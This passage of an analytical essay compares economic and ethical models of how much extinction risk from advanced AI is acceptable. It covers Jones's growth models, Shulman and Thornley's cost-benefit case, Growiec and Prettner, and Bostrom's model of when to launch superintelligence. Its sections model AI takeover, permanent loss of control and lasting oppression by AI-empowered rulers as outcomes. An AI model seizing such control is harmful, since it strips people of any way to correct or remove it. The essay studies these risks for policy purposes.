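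The effectiveness of spending is therefore the weakest point in the argument, because nobody has measured it. Spending 15.8% of US GDP would cost over $4 trillion a year, and the model doesn't specify what that money would buy. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) builds a different model around this unknown, in which an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger AI and safety research. In a scenario based on forecasters' judgements, development at full speed brings a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI. If the company works only on safety for a time and then resumes development, the chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. This result assumes that safety research is somewhat less productive than the forecasters' judgements imply. If it is much less productive,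 the same protection could require years of delay.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using rules that US agencies already follow. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, or 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

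Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures that includes new vaccines, monitoring of waste water for dangerous pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. Their calculation goes as follows:

- The package costs less than $400 billion over a decade and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- This saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
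- The benefit might come only at the end of the decade. Discounting it at 7% a year, the highest rate in official guidance, leaves $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious. The paper's best guess is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. If the calculation also uses the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio is above 20.

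However, most of the package addresses pandemics, and AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of it, so we cannot infer the return on AI work from the total. Under the same cautious assumptions, for example, $10 billion for AI would pay for itself, counting only benefits to Americans now alive, if it lowered the decade's risk by about 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000.

Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce risk. In Jones's main case, the first $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley expect from their package against all three dangers. Both analyses still favour a large increase in spending. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year. That figure has surely grown since, but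 for comparison, 1% of US GDP is about $280 billion.

### How priorities change when only living people count

In Thomas's example, a one-in-a-billion reduction in extinction risk is worth more on the total view than the welfare of everyone alive. If a life is valued at $10 million, the same reduction is worth one cent to each living person, or $3.3 million to the population of the United States. Living people's interests thus justify a great deal of safety work, but only until the next reduction in risk costs more than it is worth to them.

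Shulman and Thornley see this limit as an advantage. A government that gave overwhelming weight to the loss of future generations could justify cutting pensions, medical care and the arts to pay for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that voters would not accept this, so a democracy cannot base its policy on the argument from future people.

Leaving out future people also changes which risks matter most. A catastrophe that kills five billion of nine billion people is five-ninths as bad as extinction for those now alive, while on the total view it may be a minor setback if humanity recovers. Nuclear war therefore becomes a higher priority. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that one permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. Refuges where a few thousand people could survive and rebuild become a lower priority, because they would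 save almost nobody now alive.

Shulman and Thornley argue that these differences matter little in practice, because the best measures against extinction are also cheap ways to save living people, and each further measure achieves less. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only a further quarter of a point.

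They also think that governments could fund refuges with money that citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually. Surveys suggest that this moral concern can grow. In one, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

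The case that the two approaches agree is weaker for slowing AI down. Research grants and better monitoring cost living people little, but a long delay could deprive them of cures and higher incomes that they would otherwise live to enjoy. Whether they should accept such a delay depends on how much AI would benefit them.

### Growth against extinction: the simple model

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which appeared in a journal in 2024, Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. Suppose they can run an advanced AI for T years. Each year raises consumption at a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then enjoy a constant level of consumption, c, for ever. The expected value is

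e^(−δT) × (N / ρ) × u(c)

The first term is the chance of survival. N is the number of people, ρ is the discount rate, and dividing by ρ adds up the welfare of all future years.

The result depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Under log utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at rate g for T years, then u(c) = 6 + gT. The 6 comes from the value of a year of life in the United States, about $250,000, divided by the $40,000 or so that an average person consumed in a year.

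One more year of AI adds g to each survivor's welfare, but it also brings a probability δ of losing all of that welfare. People should keep the AI running until the gain equals the expected loss:

g = δ × (6 + gT), which gives T = 1/δ − 6/g

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, people should run the AI for T = 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over that period, consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is 33%. With a 2% yearly risk, T = 50 − 60 is negative, so people should never run the AI. Running it stops being worthwhile when the yearly risk reaches 1.67%. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so the example mainly shows how sensitive the decision is to the yearly risk, which nobody knows.

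Living people would also disagree among themselves, because poorer people value a year of life at fewer years' consumption. If someone consumes a tenth as much as the average American, for example, the 6 in the formula becomes 3.7. With a yearly extinction risk of 2%, this person would want the AI to run for 13 years, at a 23% chance of extinction, while the average American would not run it at all. Attitudes to risk differ too. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones warns that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

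### Diminishing returns and longer lives

Log utility has no upper limit, so enough consumption can compensate for almost any risk. Many economists think the value of extra consumption falls faster than log utility implies. They measure how fast it falls with a number, γ, which is 1 for log utility, with higher values meaning a faster decline. If γ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise welfare above a certain limit.

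With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, the best running time for the AI falls from 40 years to 4.5. Consumption then rises by 57% instead of 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 4%. With γ = 3, the best running time is 2.4 years and the total risk is 2%. People who already live well gain little from becoming much richer, but they would lose everything in an extinction.

Jones also builds a fuller model in which people either adopt AI permanently or never do. Adoption brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which adopting AI is still worthwhile.

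| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, while longer lives justify a risk of more than one in four. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Someone who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some chance of dying from AI in return for a cure, and diminishing returns to consumption do not weaken the reason to accept it.

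The comparison treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different and would accept less extinction risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) studies that difference. One reason for it is that people can make up for individual deaths by having children, which is impossible if everyone dies. This is a strong objection for anyone who cares whether humanity continues, but a much weaker one on presentism, where the loss consists of what happens to each living person.

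### Why population size drops out

In the simple model, N and ρ have no effect on the best running time. Both multiply the whole expression, so they scale the benefit of growth and the loss from extinction by the same factor. A planner who counts only the eight billion living people would choose 40 years, and so would one who also counts trillions of future people.

This result can easily mislead because it depends on the model's assumptions that every future person would get the full benefit of AI-driven growth and that, without it, they would remain at today's living standard. Under these assumptions, future people have proportionally as much to gain from AI as people alive now, so population size cancels.

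The cancelling stops if growth would continue anyway. As an illustration, keep the simple model with log utility, but let consumption grow at a rate h after the AI stops. This adds h/ρ to the 6 in the formula:

T = 1/δ − (6 + h/ρ) / g

With later growth of 2% a year, a yearly risk of 1% and a discount rate of 2%, the best running time is 30 years instead of 40. It falls to 20 years with a discount rate of 1%, and to zero with 0.5%. A lower discount rate gives more weight to later generations, who would become rich without the gamble and would lose everything if it failed. *Astronomical Waste* relies on the same contrast between a temporary delay and a permanent loss.

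The fuller model already includes growth without AI, so the discount rate matters there. The future loses weight at a yearly rate r, which equals people's impatience minus the birth rate plus the death rate. For infinite consumption with γ = 2 and no change in mortality, the highest acceptable risk is

1/7 × 1 / (1 + 0.02/r)

This is 7.1% when r is 2%, as in the table, and 3.1% when r is 0.55%. It approaches zero as r does, because no finite gain to each person can justify risking an unlimited future.

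The acceptable extinction risk also depends on how AI changes the size of the population. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so halving the death rate makes the population grow faster permanently. When Jones gives the future more weight by lowering the rate of impatience minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%, the acceptable risk with halved mortality and infinite consumption rises from 30% to 91% for γ = 2. In a simpler example with a constant number of births, doubling life expectancy doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

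Setting births to zero in the same equation restricts it to people now alive. If they do not discount their own futures, infinite consumption and a halved death rate justify a risk of 52%, mainly because their remaining life expectancy doubles. Counting people born later raises this to 91%. If living people discount their own futures at 1%, the figure for them is 30%, the same as in the table, so Jones's main results also hold for someone who counts only the living. Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence covers the choice facing living people in more detail.

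The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) lets AI affect births as well as deaths, for example by making digital people possible. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable extinction risk rises from 30% in the original model to 52%. A high enough growth rate would justify accepting near-certain extinction, which harsimony regards as a fault in the model. If each extra person adds less value than the one before, the acceptable risk falls to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly that value declines. This adjustment is incompatible with the total view, which counts equally good lives equally.

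### Average and total welfare

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) examines this dependence on population. It compares a future in which humans stay in charge and growth is 1.75% with futures in which AI takes over economic and political decisions. After a takeover, consumption grows by up to 40% a year if the AI's goals fit human flourishing, but everyone may die, either at once or later, if they do not.

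Their main calculations use what they call Millian welfare, the average welfare of the people alive at each moment, added up over time. Extinction is a great loss on this measure because every later year contributes nothing, whereas it might make little difference on the average view. Benthamite welfare multiplies each year's average by the number of people alive, which gives a discounted version of the total view.

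Counting more people, by switching from Millian to Benthamite welfare, can make a planner accept either more or less extinction risk. If population grows at a steady rate n, the switch only lowers the discount rate from ρ to ρ − n. Suppose ρ is 3%, AI-driven growth is 30% and, for illustration, n is 2%, so the discount rate falls to 1%. With log utility, this raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 45% to 69%, because later generations would be enormously rich and now have more weight. With γ = 1.5, it lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.22%.

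The equivalence holds only while AI leaves population growth unchanged. Growiec and Prettner point out that a powerful AI could choose the size of the population. An AI that maximised Benthamite welfare might create as many people as possible with lives barely worth living, while one that maximised Millian welfare would have a reason to keep numbers low, through birth control or even killing.

Discounting can also have much the same effect as ignoring future people. With a 3% discount rate, 30% growth and γ = 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI takeover. Welfare that far in the future has only 0.3% of the weight of present welfare. A presentist could accept the same trade-off for a different reason, since everyone alive today would probably be dead by then.

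The acceptable risk of 0.28% is far below the limits that Jones finds, largely because of where Growiec and Prettner set the zero point of welfare. They set it at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so no amount of growth could justify a risk of even half a percent. The same assumptions make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using Jones's 6 and leaving everything else unchanged would raise the acceptable risk to about 16%, which is more than 50 times the published figure but still low for a technology that promises 30% growth.

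Their estimates of what people should pay for safety depend less on this choice. With log utility, a planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure would be about 80%. The planner would give up 25% to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later.

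These sacrifices are smaller than they sound, because the economy is growing by 30% a year. People who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would be back at today's living standard in about seven years. The figures also assume that the sacrifice would eliminate the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do. They therefore measure how much is at stake, and a sensible safety budget would also depend on how much the spending could reduce the risk.

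### Oppression in models of growth and survival

The growth models do not treat lasting oppression as a separate outcome. Growiec and Prettner include permanent human disempowerment in their definition of doom, but they assign doom a value of zero, the same as death. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises work like Jones's for assuming that misaligned superintelligence would harm people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that consumption, total welfare and survival leave out much of what would make life with advanced AI good.

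For people now alive, the harm from oppression depends on how bad it is and how much of their lives they would spend under it. In the earlier illustration, mild oppression harmed them 80% as much as extinction. That share would be smaller if the regime took decades to form, and zero if it began only after they had died. Medical progress would raise the share, since people who lived to 200 could spend most of their lives under a government they had no way to remove.

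## The interests of living people: Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In Jones's models, longer lives justify much more extinction risk than higher incomes do. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a model around longer lives. He uses it to calculate when launching superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in almost every field, would be best for people alive today. In 2003 Bostrom argued from the total view that one percentage point of risk reduction was worth millions of years of delay. In the 2026 model he uses a presentist view instead, and the best delay is usually a few months or years.

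Bostrom thinks AI development is more like a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. The patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without surgery. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might be able to prevent many of these deaths.

### Launch now or never

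The simplest version of the model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the same as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.

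If launching kills everyone at once with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. The general version allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly chance of death before the launch, m1 is the yearly chance of death after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. If life afterwards is twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 98.6%.

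The break-even risk is much lower if superintelligence does less for health. The risk is 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, or 67% if life is also twice as good. The exact size of a very large gain hardly affects the break-even risk. Bostrom gives a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years in IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026), and even the lower figure gives a break-even risk of about 97%.

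### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose the launch would kill everyone with probability p0 if it happened today, and that research cuts this risk by a fraction g each year. Bostrom converts g into a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g), so that the risk after t years is p0 × e^(−rt). A person's expected remaining years are then

(1 − e^(−m0 × t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−rt)) / m1

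The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest at

t* = (1/r) × ln(p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1))

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, people should launch immediately.

If the initial risk is 20% and safety progress is 10% a year, p0 is 0.2 and r is 0.105. With m0 at 0.025 (1/40) and m1 at 0.0007 (1/1,400), the expression inside the logarithm is 1.07, and t* is 0.67 years, or about 8 months.

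A rough calculation shows why the wait is so short. A year's delay lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, which raises the chance of a very long life by two percentage points for each person still alive. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the delay also lowers the average person's chance by two points. Because the gain and the loss are so close, the timing makes little difference. An immediate launch gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting 8 months adds less than one year.

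The formula implies that people should launch once the risk falls to a certain level, however high it was at the start. With safety progress of 10% a year, that level is 18.6%. If the initial risk is 50%, it takes 9.4 years to fall that far.

In Bostrom's model, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. With an initial risk of 50%, the best choice is to launch at once if progress is 1% a year, because waiting reduces the risk too little. The best wait is 9.4 years if progress is 10% a year, 3.9 years if it is 50% and 1.7 years if it is 90%.

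In the 20% case, the best wait depends heavily on two of the model's assumptions. The first is how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, the best wait would be almost 11 years instead of 8 months.

The other is the death rate. A constant 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan but is too high for the near future. About 170,000 of the world's roughly eight billion people die each day, which is less than 0.8% a year, because most people are young and will die decades from now. Replacing 2.5% with 0.78% in the formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but a more realistic rate would still give a wait of several years.

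### Discounting, quality of life and attitudes to risk

Bostrom then refines the model to allow that people may care less about years that are further away, that life after superintelligence may be better as well as longer, and that each extra year may add less value than the one before. The next table gives the best waiting time in four cases from the fuller tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

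| Assumptions | 20% risk, 10% yearly progress | 50% risk, no progress | 50% risk, 10% yearly progress | 80% risk, 1% yearly progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | Launch now | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | Never launch | 11.3 years | 76 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 27 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | Launch now | 8.4 years | 32 years |
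| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good, no risk aversion | Launch now | Launch now | 4.1 years | 2.6 months |

Discounting has the most striking effect when the risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress. At a 3% discount rate, a normal remaining life is worth about 18 undiscounted years and a 1,400-year life is worth about 33. A 50% chance of the longer life is worth half of 33, which is less than 18, so people should never launch. By the same calculation, discounting lowers the break-even risk for an immediate launch from 97% to 44%.

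If life after the launch would be twice as good, launching now is again the better choice. But even an unlimited improvement would not always justify launching immediately, because people who die in the launch never enjoy it. With a 50% risk, 10% yearly progress in safety and a 3% discount rate, the best choice is still to wait about three and a half years.

Risk aversion has a modest effect because Bostrom assumes a modest amount of it. He sets the curvature parameter γ, which here applies to years of life, at only 0.26, a typical figure from studies in health economics. Jones used values of 2 or 3, but applied them to consumption. Someone with the risk aversion Bostrom assumes would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling the rest of their life. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a 50% chance, but many would surely also refuse 40%, or even 10%, and they would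 want to wait longer than the table suggests.

Launching is often still very dangerous when it becomes worthwhile. If people are risk-averse, and the chance that a launch would kill everyone starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they launch after 8.4 years, when that chance is still 21%.

### A short pause once the system exists

Bostrom divides the time before superintelligence is launched into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could deploy, and phase 2 is a deliberate pause before they deploy it. Safety research should speed up at the start of phase 2, because researchers can then study the real system, probe it for failures and use its abilities in their own work. It should slow down later as they run out of easy problems.

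In a typical scenario, research cuts the risk by 5% a year during phase 1. In phase 2 the rate is 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. These assumed rates imply that the first 1.3 years of the pause remove almost half of the remaining risk, a reduction that would take nearly 13 years at the phase 1 rate. The table gives the best length of pause, taking into account discounting, a doubled quality of life and risk aversion.

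| Risk at the start of phase 1 | System exists now | System exists in 5 years | System exists in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |

Many of the answers are 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because safety progress slows down at those points.

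If people could also shorten phase 1, they often should. When the system is ten years away and the risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan in the model is to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 8.7 years earlier than planned. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on researchers learning much more from the finished system than from its predecessors, and on developers being able to pause once they have it.

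The advice to hurry matters less if phase 1 is nearly over. Some forecasters in late 2026 expected it to last only another year or two. Häggström reports in *Full speed ahead!* that in early 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was already predicting what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by late 2026 or within a few years. If such forecasts are right, the first column of the table is the most relevant. Hurrying would save little time, and the model's main recommendation is a pause of a year or more unless the risk is already low.

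So far the model assumes that people know how high the risk is. In another version, the risk when the system first exists is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%. Developers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers no longer need to hold back systems that look safe. Such tests rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they are useful only if the people in charge act on the results.

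The best length of pause also depends on ordinary mortality. If other medical advances cut the death rate to 0.07% before the launch, far fewer people would die during the wait. With the system available now and a 50% risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. One commenter on the paper complained that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such advances are. Bostrom expects them to spread slowly because new treatments need long clinical trials, and thinks a sudden change in mortality around that time would more likely be an increase.

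A real pause could also go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including secret development in less cooperative countries, a shift towards military projects and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. wolajacy (2026) worries most about a permanent ban, arguing in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that AI progress depends on investors' momentum and would be hard to restart.

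The model can show how much this worry should count. For example, suppose the 1.3-year pause, modeled without discounting or other refinements, might turn into a permanent ban. If the initial risk is 50%, the pause is worthwhile as long as the chance of a permanent ban is at most 31%. If the initial risk is 20%, the limit is 8%.

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer alone relatively attractive, because it only uses up that developer's lead and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months at most, so a pause of 1.3 years would need an agreement between rivals or government action.

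### Who gains from an early launch

An average lifespan hides large differences between people. For example, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the basic formula implies that someone aged about 80 with eight years left should want a launch as soon as the risk is below 54%, while someone aged 20 with 60 years left should want to wait until it falls to 13%. If the risk is now 20%, that wait would be four years.

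People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore argues that giving extra weight to the welfare of the worse off, as prioritarians do, makes the best launch date earlier. This holds for poorer countries despite their younger populations, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The argument changes if the worse off are those who have not yet had a full life. On a view Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. The old would then gain little from superintelligence and the young would risk a great deal, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view. He argues that old age seems unappealing mainly because of illness, pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. In one study of hospital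 patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that old people value the time they have left, although we can't infer from it whether they would want centuries more.

### The same choice for humanity's long-term survival

Bostrom leaves the impersonal side of the question for future work. The following illustrative comparison keeps the structure of the basic model but changes whose interests count.

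Suppose a planner cares only about whether humanity survives in the long run. The planner has no reason to hurry on account of individual deaths, since new generations replace the people who die. The cost of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. We therefore replace the 2.5% yearly chance of death with the background hazard of extinction, h. Assume also that a successful launch removes this hazard, that h is constant until then, and that a surviving future is equally valuable whenever it begins. The best launch time is

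t = (1/r) × ln(p0 × (h + r) / h)

With an initial risk of 20%, safety progress of 10% a year and a yearly risk from other dangers (h) of 0.1%, the planner's best delay is about 29 years. With the same initial risk and rate of safety progress, the best delay for people now alive is 8 months. In both cases the first year of delay adds two percentage points of safety, but the planner loses only 0.08 points to other dangers.

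The next table compares four launch dates in this case, still using the model's constant 2.5% death rate for individuals.

| Launch after | Extinction risk from the launch | Expected remaining years for someone alive now | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 20% | 1,120 | 80% |
| 8 months | 18.6% | 1,121 | 81% |
| 11 years | 6.3% | 1,006 | 93% |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 692 | 96% |

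Waiting 29 years would reduce the life expectancy of people now alive by about 38%, because just over half of them would die before the launch. But most of humanity's gain from waiting comes in the first 11 years, and waiting that long would reduce the life expectancy of the living by only about 10%. A compromise between the two perspectives would therefore sacrifice much less than one might expect from the gap between 8 months and 29 years.

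The planner's optimal wait depends heavily on h, which nobody knows. It is 8 years if h is 1% and 51 years if h is 0.01%. If h were 2.5%, the planner would wait only 5 months, since humanity would then be as likely to die in a given year as the average person is in the model. The rate of safety progress also matters and can widen the gap between the two perspectives. If research cuts the risk by only 2% a year, people now alive should launch immediately, while the planner should wait more than 70 years.

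Binder reached essentially the same rule in 2021, in a model that Bostrom cites as earlier work. Binder weighed the danger of launching superintelligence against the extinction risk of waiting. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch falls to the yearly background risk of extinction. With the figures used here, that happens when the launch risk is just under 1%. Applying the same rule to individual mortality, with 1,400 years of life to gain from a safe launch, gives Bostrom's launch risk of 18.6%.

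### What living people want

Even someone who counts only living people might reject Bostrom's account of their interests. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people don't only want years of good life for themselves, but also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for family can favor either a later or an earlier launch, since grandparents may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people may prefer to launch sooner for their parents' sake.

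That reply covers only relatives who are already alive, not grandchildren yet to be born or the wish that humanity should continue, which Bostrom left to the separate analysis of extinction risk. When another commenter reran the model for people who would sacrifice just 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, the wait in the 20% case rose from 8 months to 11 years. If they would sacrifice half, the wait was at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considers.

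Commenters disagreed about how strong this wish is. One pointed to falling birth rates and to surveys in which most people do not regard extinction as uniquely bad. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all living people lived happy lives. People can hold this view and still care much more about their own families than about distant generations. Someone needs only a moderate concern for the future to give up 10% of their life expectancy.

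Habryka also argued that earlier generations, reasoning this way, would have risked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The basic model does allow this. If success means 1,400 years of life and the alternative is 40, the model favors gambling at any chance of success above one in 35. An earlier generation with a gamble like this available would have had the same reason to take it, and would have given our existence no weight.

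Many people also say that they do not want to live for centuries. In the simple model, someone who places no value on extra years but expects superintelligence to make their remaining years twice as good would accept a risk of up to 50%, while someone content with both the length and the quality of their present life would accept none. Häggström suspects that if most people were asked what chance of being killed by AI they would accept for a thousand-year life, they would refuse even 1% and think the question absurd. Bostrom's arguments about healthy old age might change some minds, but it would be paternalistic to launch on the assumption that they will.

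Häggström mainly objects that a launch would impose its risk on everybody, whether or not they consented, whereas a heart patient can decide whether to have an operation. He does not demand unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that what is best is a separate question from who should decide, since a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final choice. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not give any company the right to act on the result. Because the best date differs so much between old and young, an average would not be a substitute for their consent.

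A harder objection starts from a footnote in Bostrom's paper, which allows the extinction risk to be read as the expected share of people who die. Jones's models also assume this equivalence. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. The commenter who reran the model thought almost everyone would find the second option morally repugnant. Yet the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because if everyone dies, nobody is left to rebuild.

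Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. The model leaves out how the benefits are shared and that each extra year may be worth less than the last. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to develop. These replies weaken the 97% figure, but the later versions of the model also treat a chance that everyone dies as equivalent to losing the same expected share of the population. One version favors launching at a 21% risk without giving extra weight to the fact that a failure would end humanity.

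Bostrom's broadest answer is that the paper examines one part of ethics at a time. He does not endorse the person-affecting stance as a complete view, but thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where different theories bargain. If so, the interests of living people are a reason against very long delays, but other considerations may outweigh it. Häggström worries that policymakers will ignore this qualification, and sees it as a way for Bostrom to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion.

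### Outcomes worse than death

In the model, a launch either kills people or gives them long, good lives. The model does not include outcomes in which people survive but wish they had not. A commenter called cousin_it thought such outcomes were likely if developers nearly succeed in controlling AI, for example by making it loyal to a few powerful people who then rule everyone else forever.

To illustrate, we can add lasting oppression to the simple model. Suppose launching carries no risk of extinction but might lead to an oppressive regime whose subjects live for 1,400 years. If a year under the regime is as bad as a year in the good future is good, the break-even probability of oppression is 49%, about half the figure for extinction. If a year under the regime is ten times as bad, the break-even probability is 9%.

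Bostrom mentions oppression among the dangers of a pause, since enforcing one might require a powerful system of control, and an exemption for national security could make a coup easier. However, his equations leave oppression out, and it is unclear whether delay would make it more or less likely overall. Some safety research might increase the risk of oppression. A technique that made AI systems obey their owners more reliably would lower the risk of extinction, and would therefore count as progress in the formula, even if it also made the owners impossible to remove.

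## Counting future people only if they will exist: oppression gains on extinction

Bostrom's model counts only people now alive, but many people who hold person-affecting views also care about those who will live later. They think about future generations much as most people think about parenthood, where nobody has to have children but anyone who does must look after them. On this view, creating a happy person is not a benefit in itself, but anyone who does come to exist should have a good life.

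Counting future people only if they will exist makes the quality of the future far more important relative to survival. Extinction would harm only the eight billion people now alive, because people who never exist lose nothing. If humanity survives, however, the conditions it creates will affect every later being, and there may be vastly more of them than there are people today. Improving those conditions could therefore matter more than making survival more likely.

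In the earlier illustration, with 10 trillion future people, extinction is a loss of 80 billion units of welfare on this view, and mild oppression is a loss of 80,064 billion, about 1,000 times as much. On the total view, work against mild oppression took priority only if it was more than 1.25 times as effective as work against extinction. On this view, it takes priority even if it is only a thousandth as effective, or a ten-thousandth as effective if there are 100 trillion future people.

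These losses don't fit on a single scale. Flourishing is better than mild oppression by 80,064, and mild oppression is better than extinction by 16, the welfare that people alive now would have under the regime. On a single scale, flourishing would be better than extinction by the sum, 80,080, but on this view it is better by only 80. Forethought's formulas, which multiply a fixed value for each future by its probability, therefore don't work here. We have to compare options in pairs, which makes decisions under risk more complicated.

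### The non-identity problem

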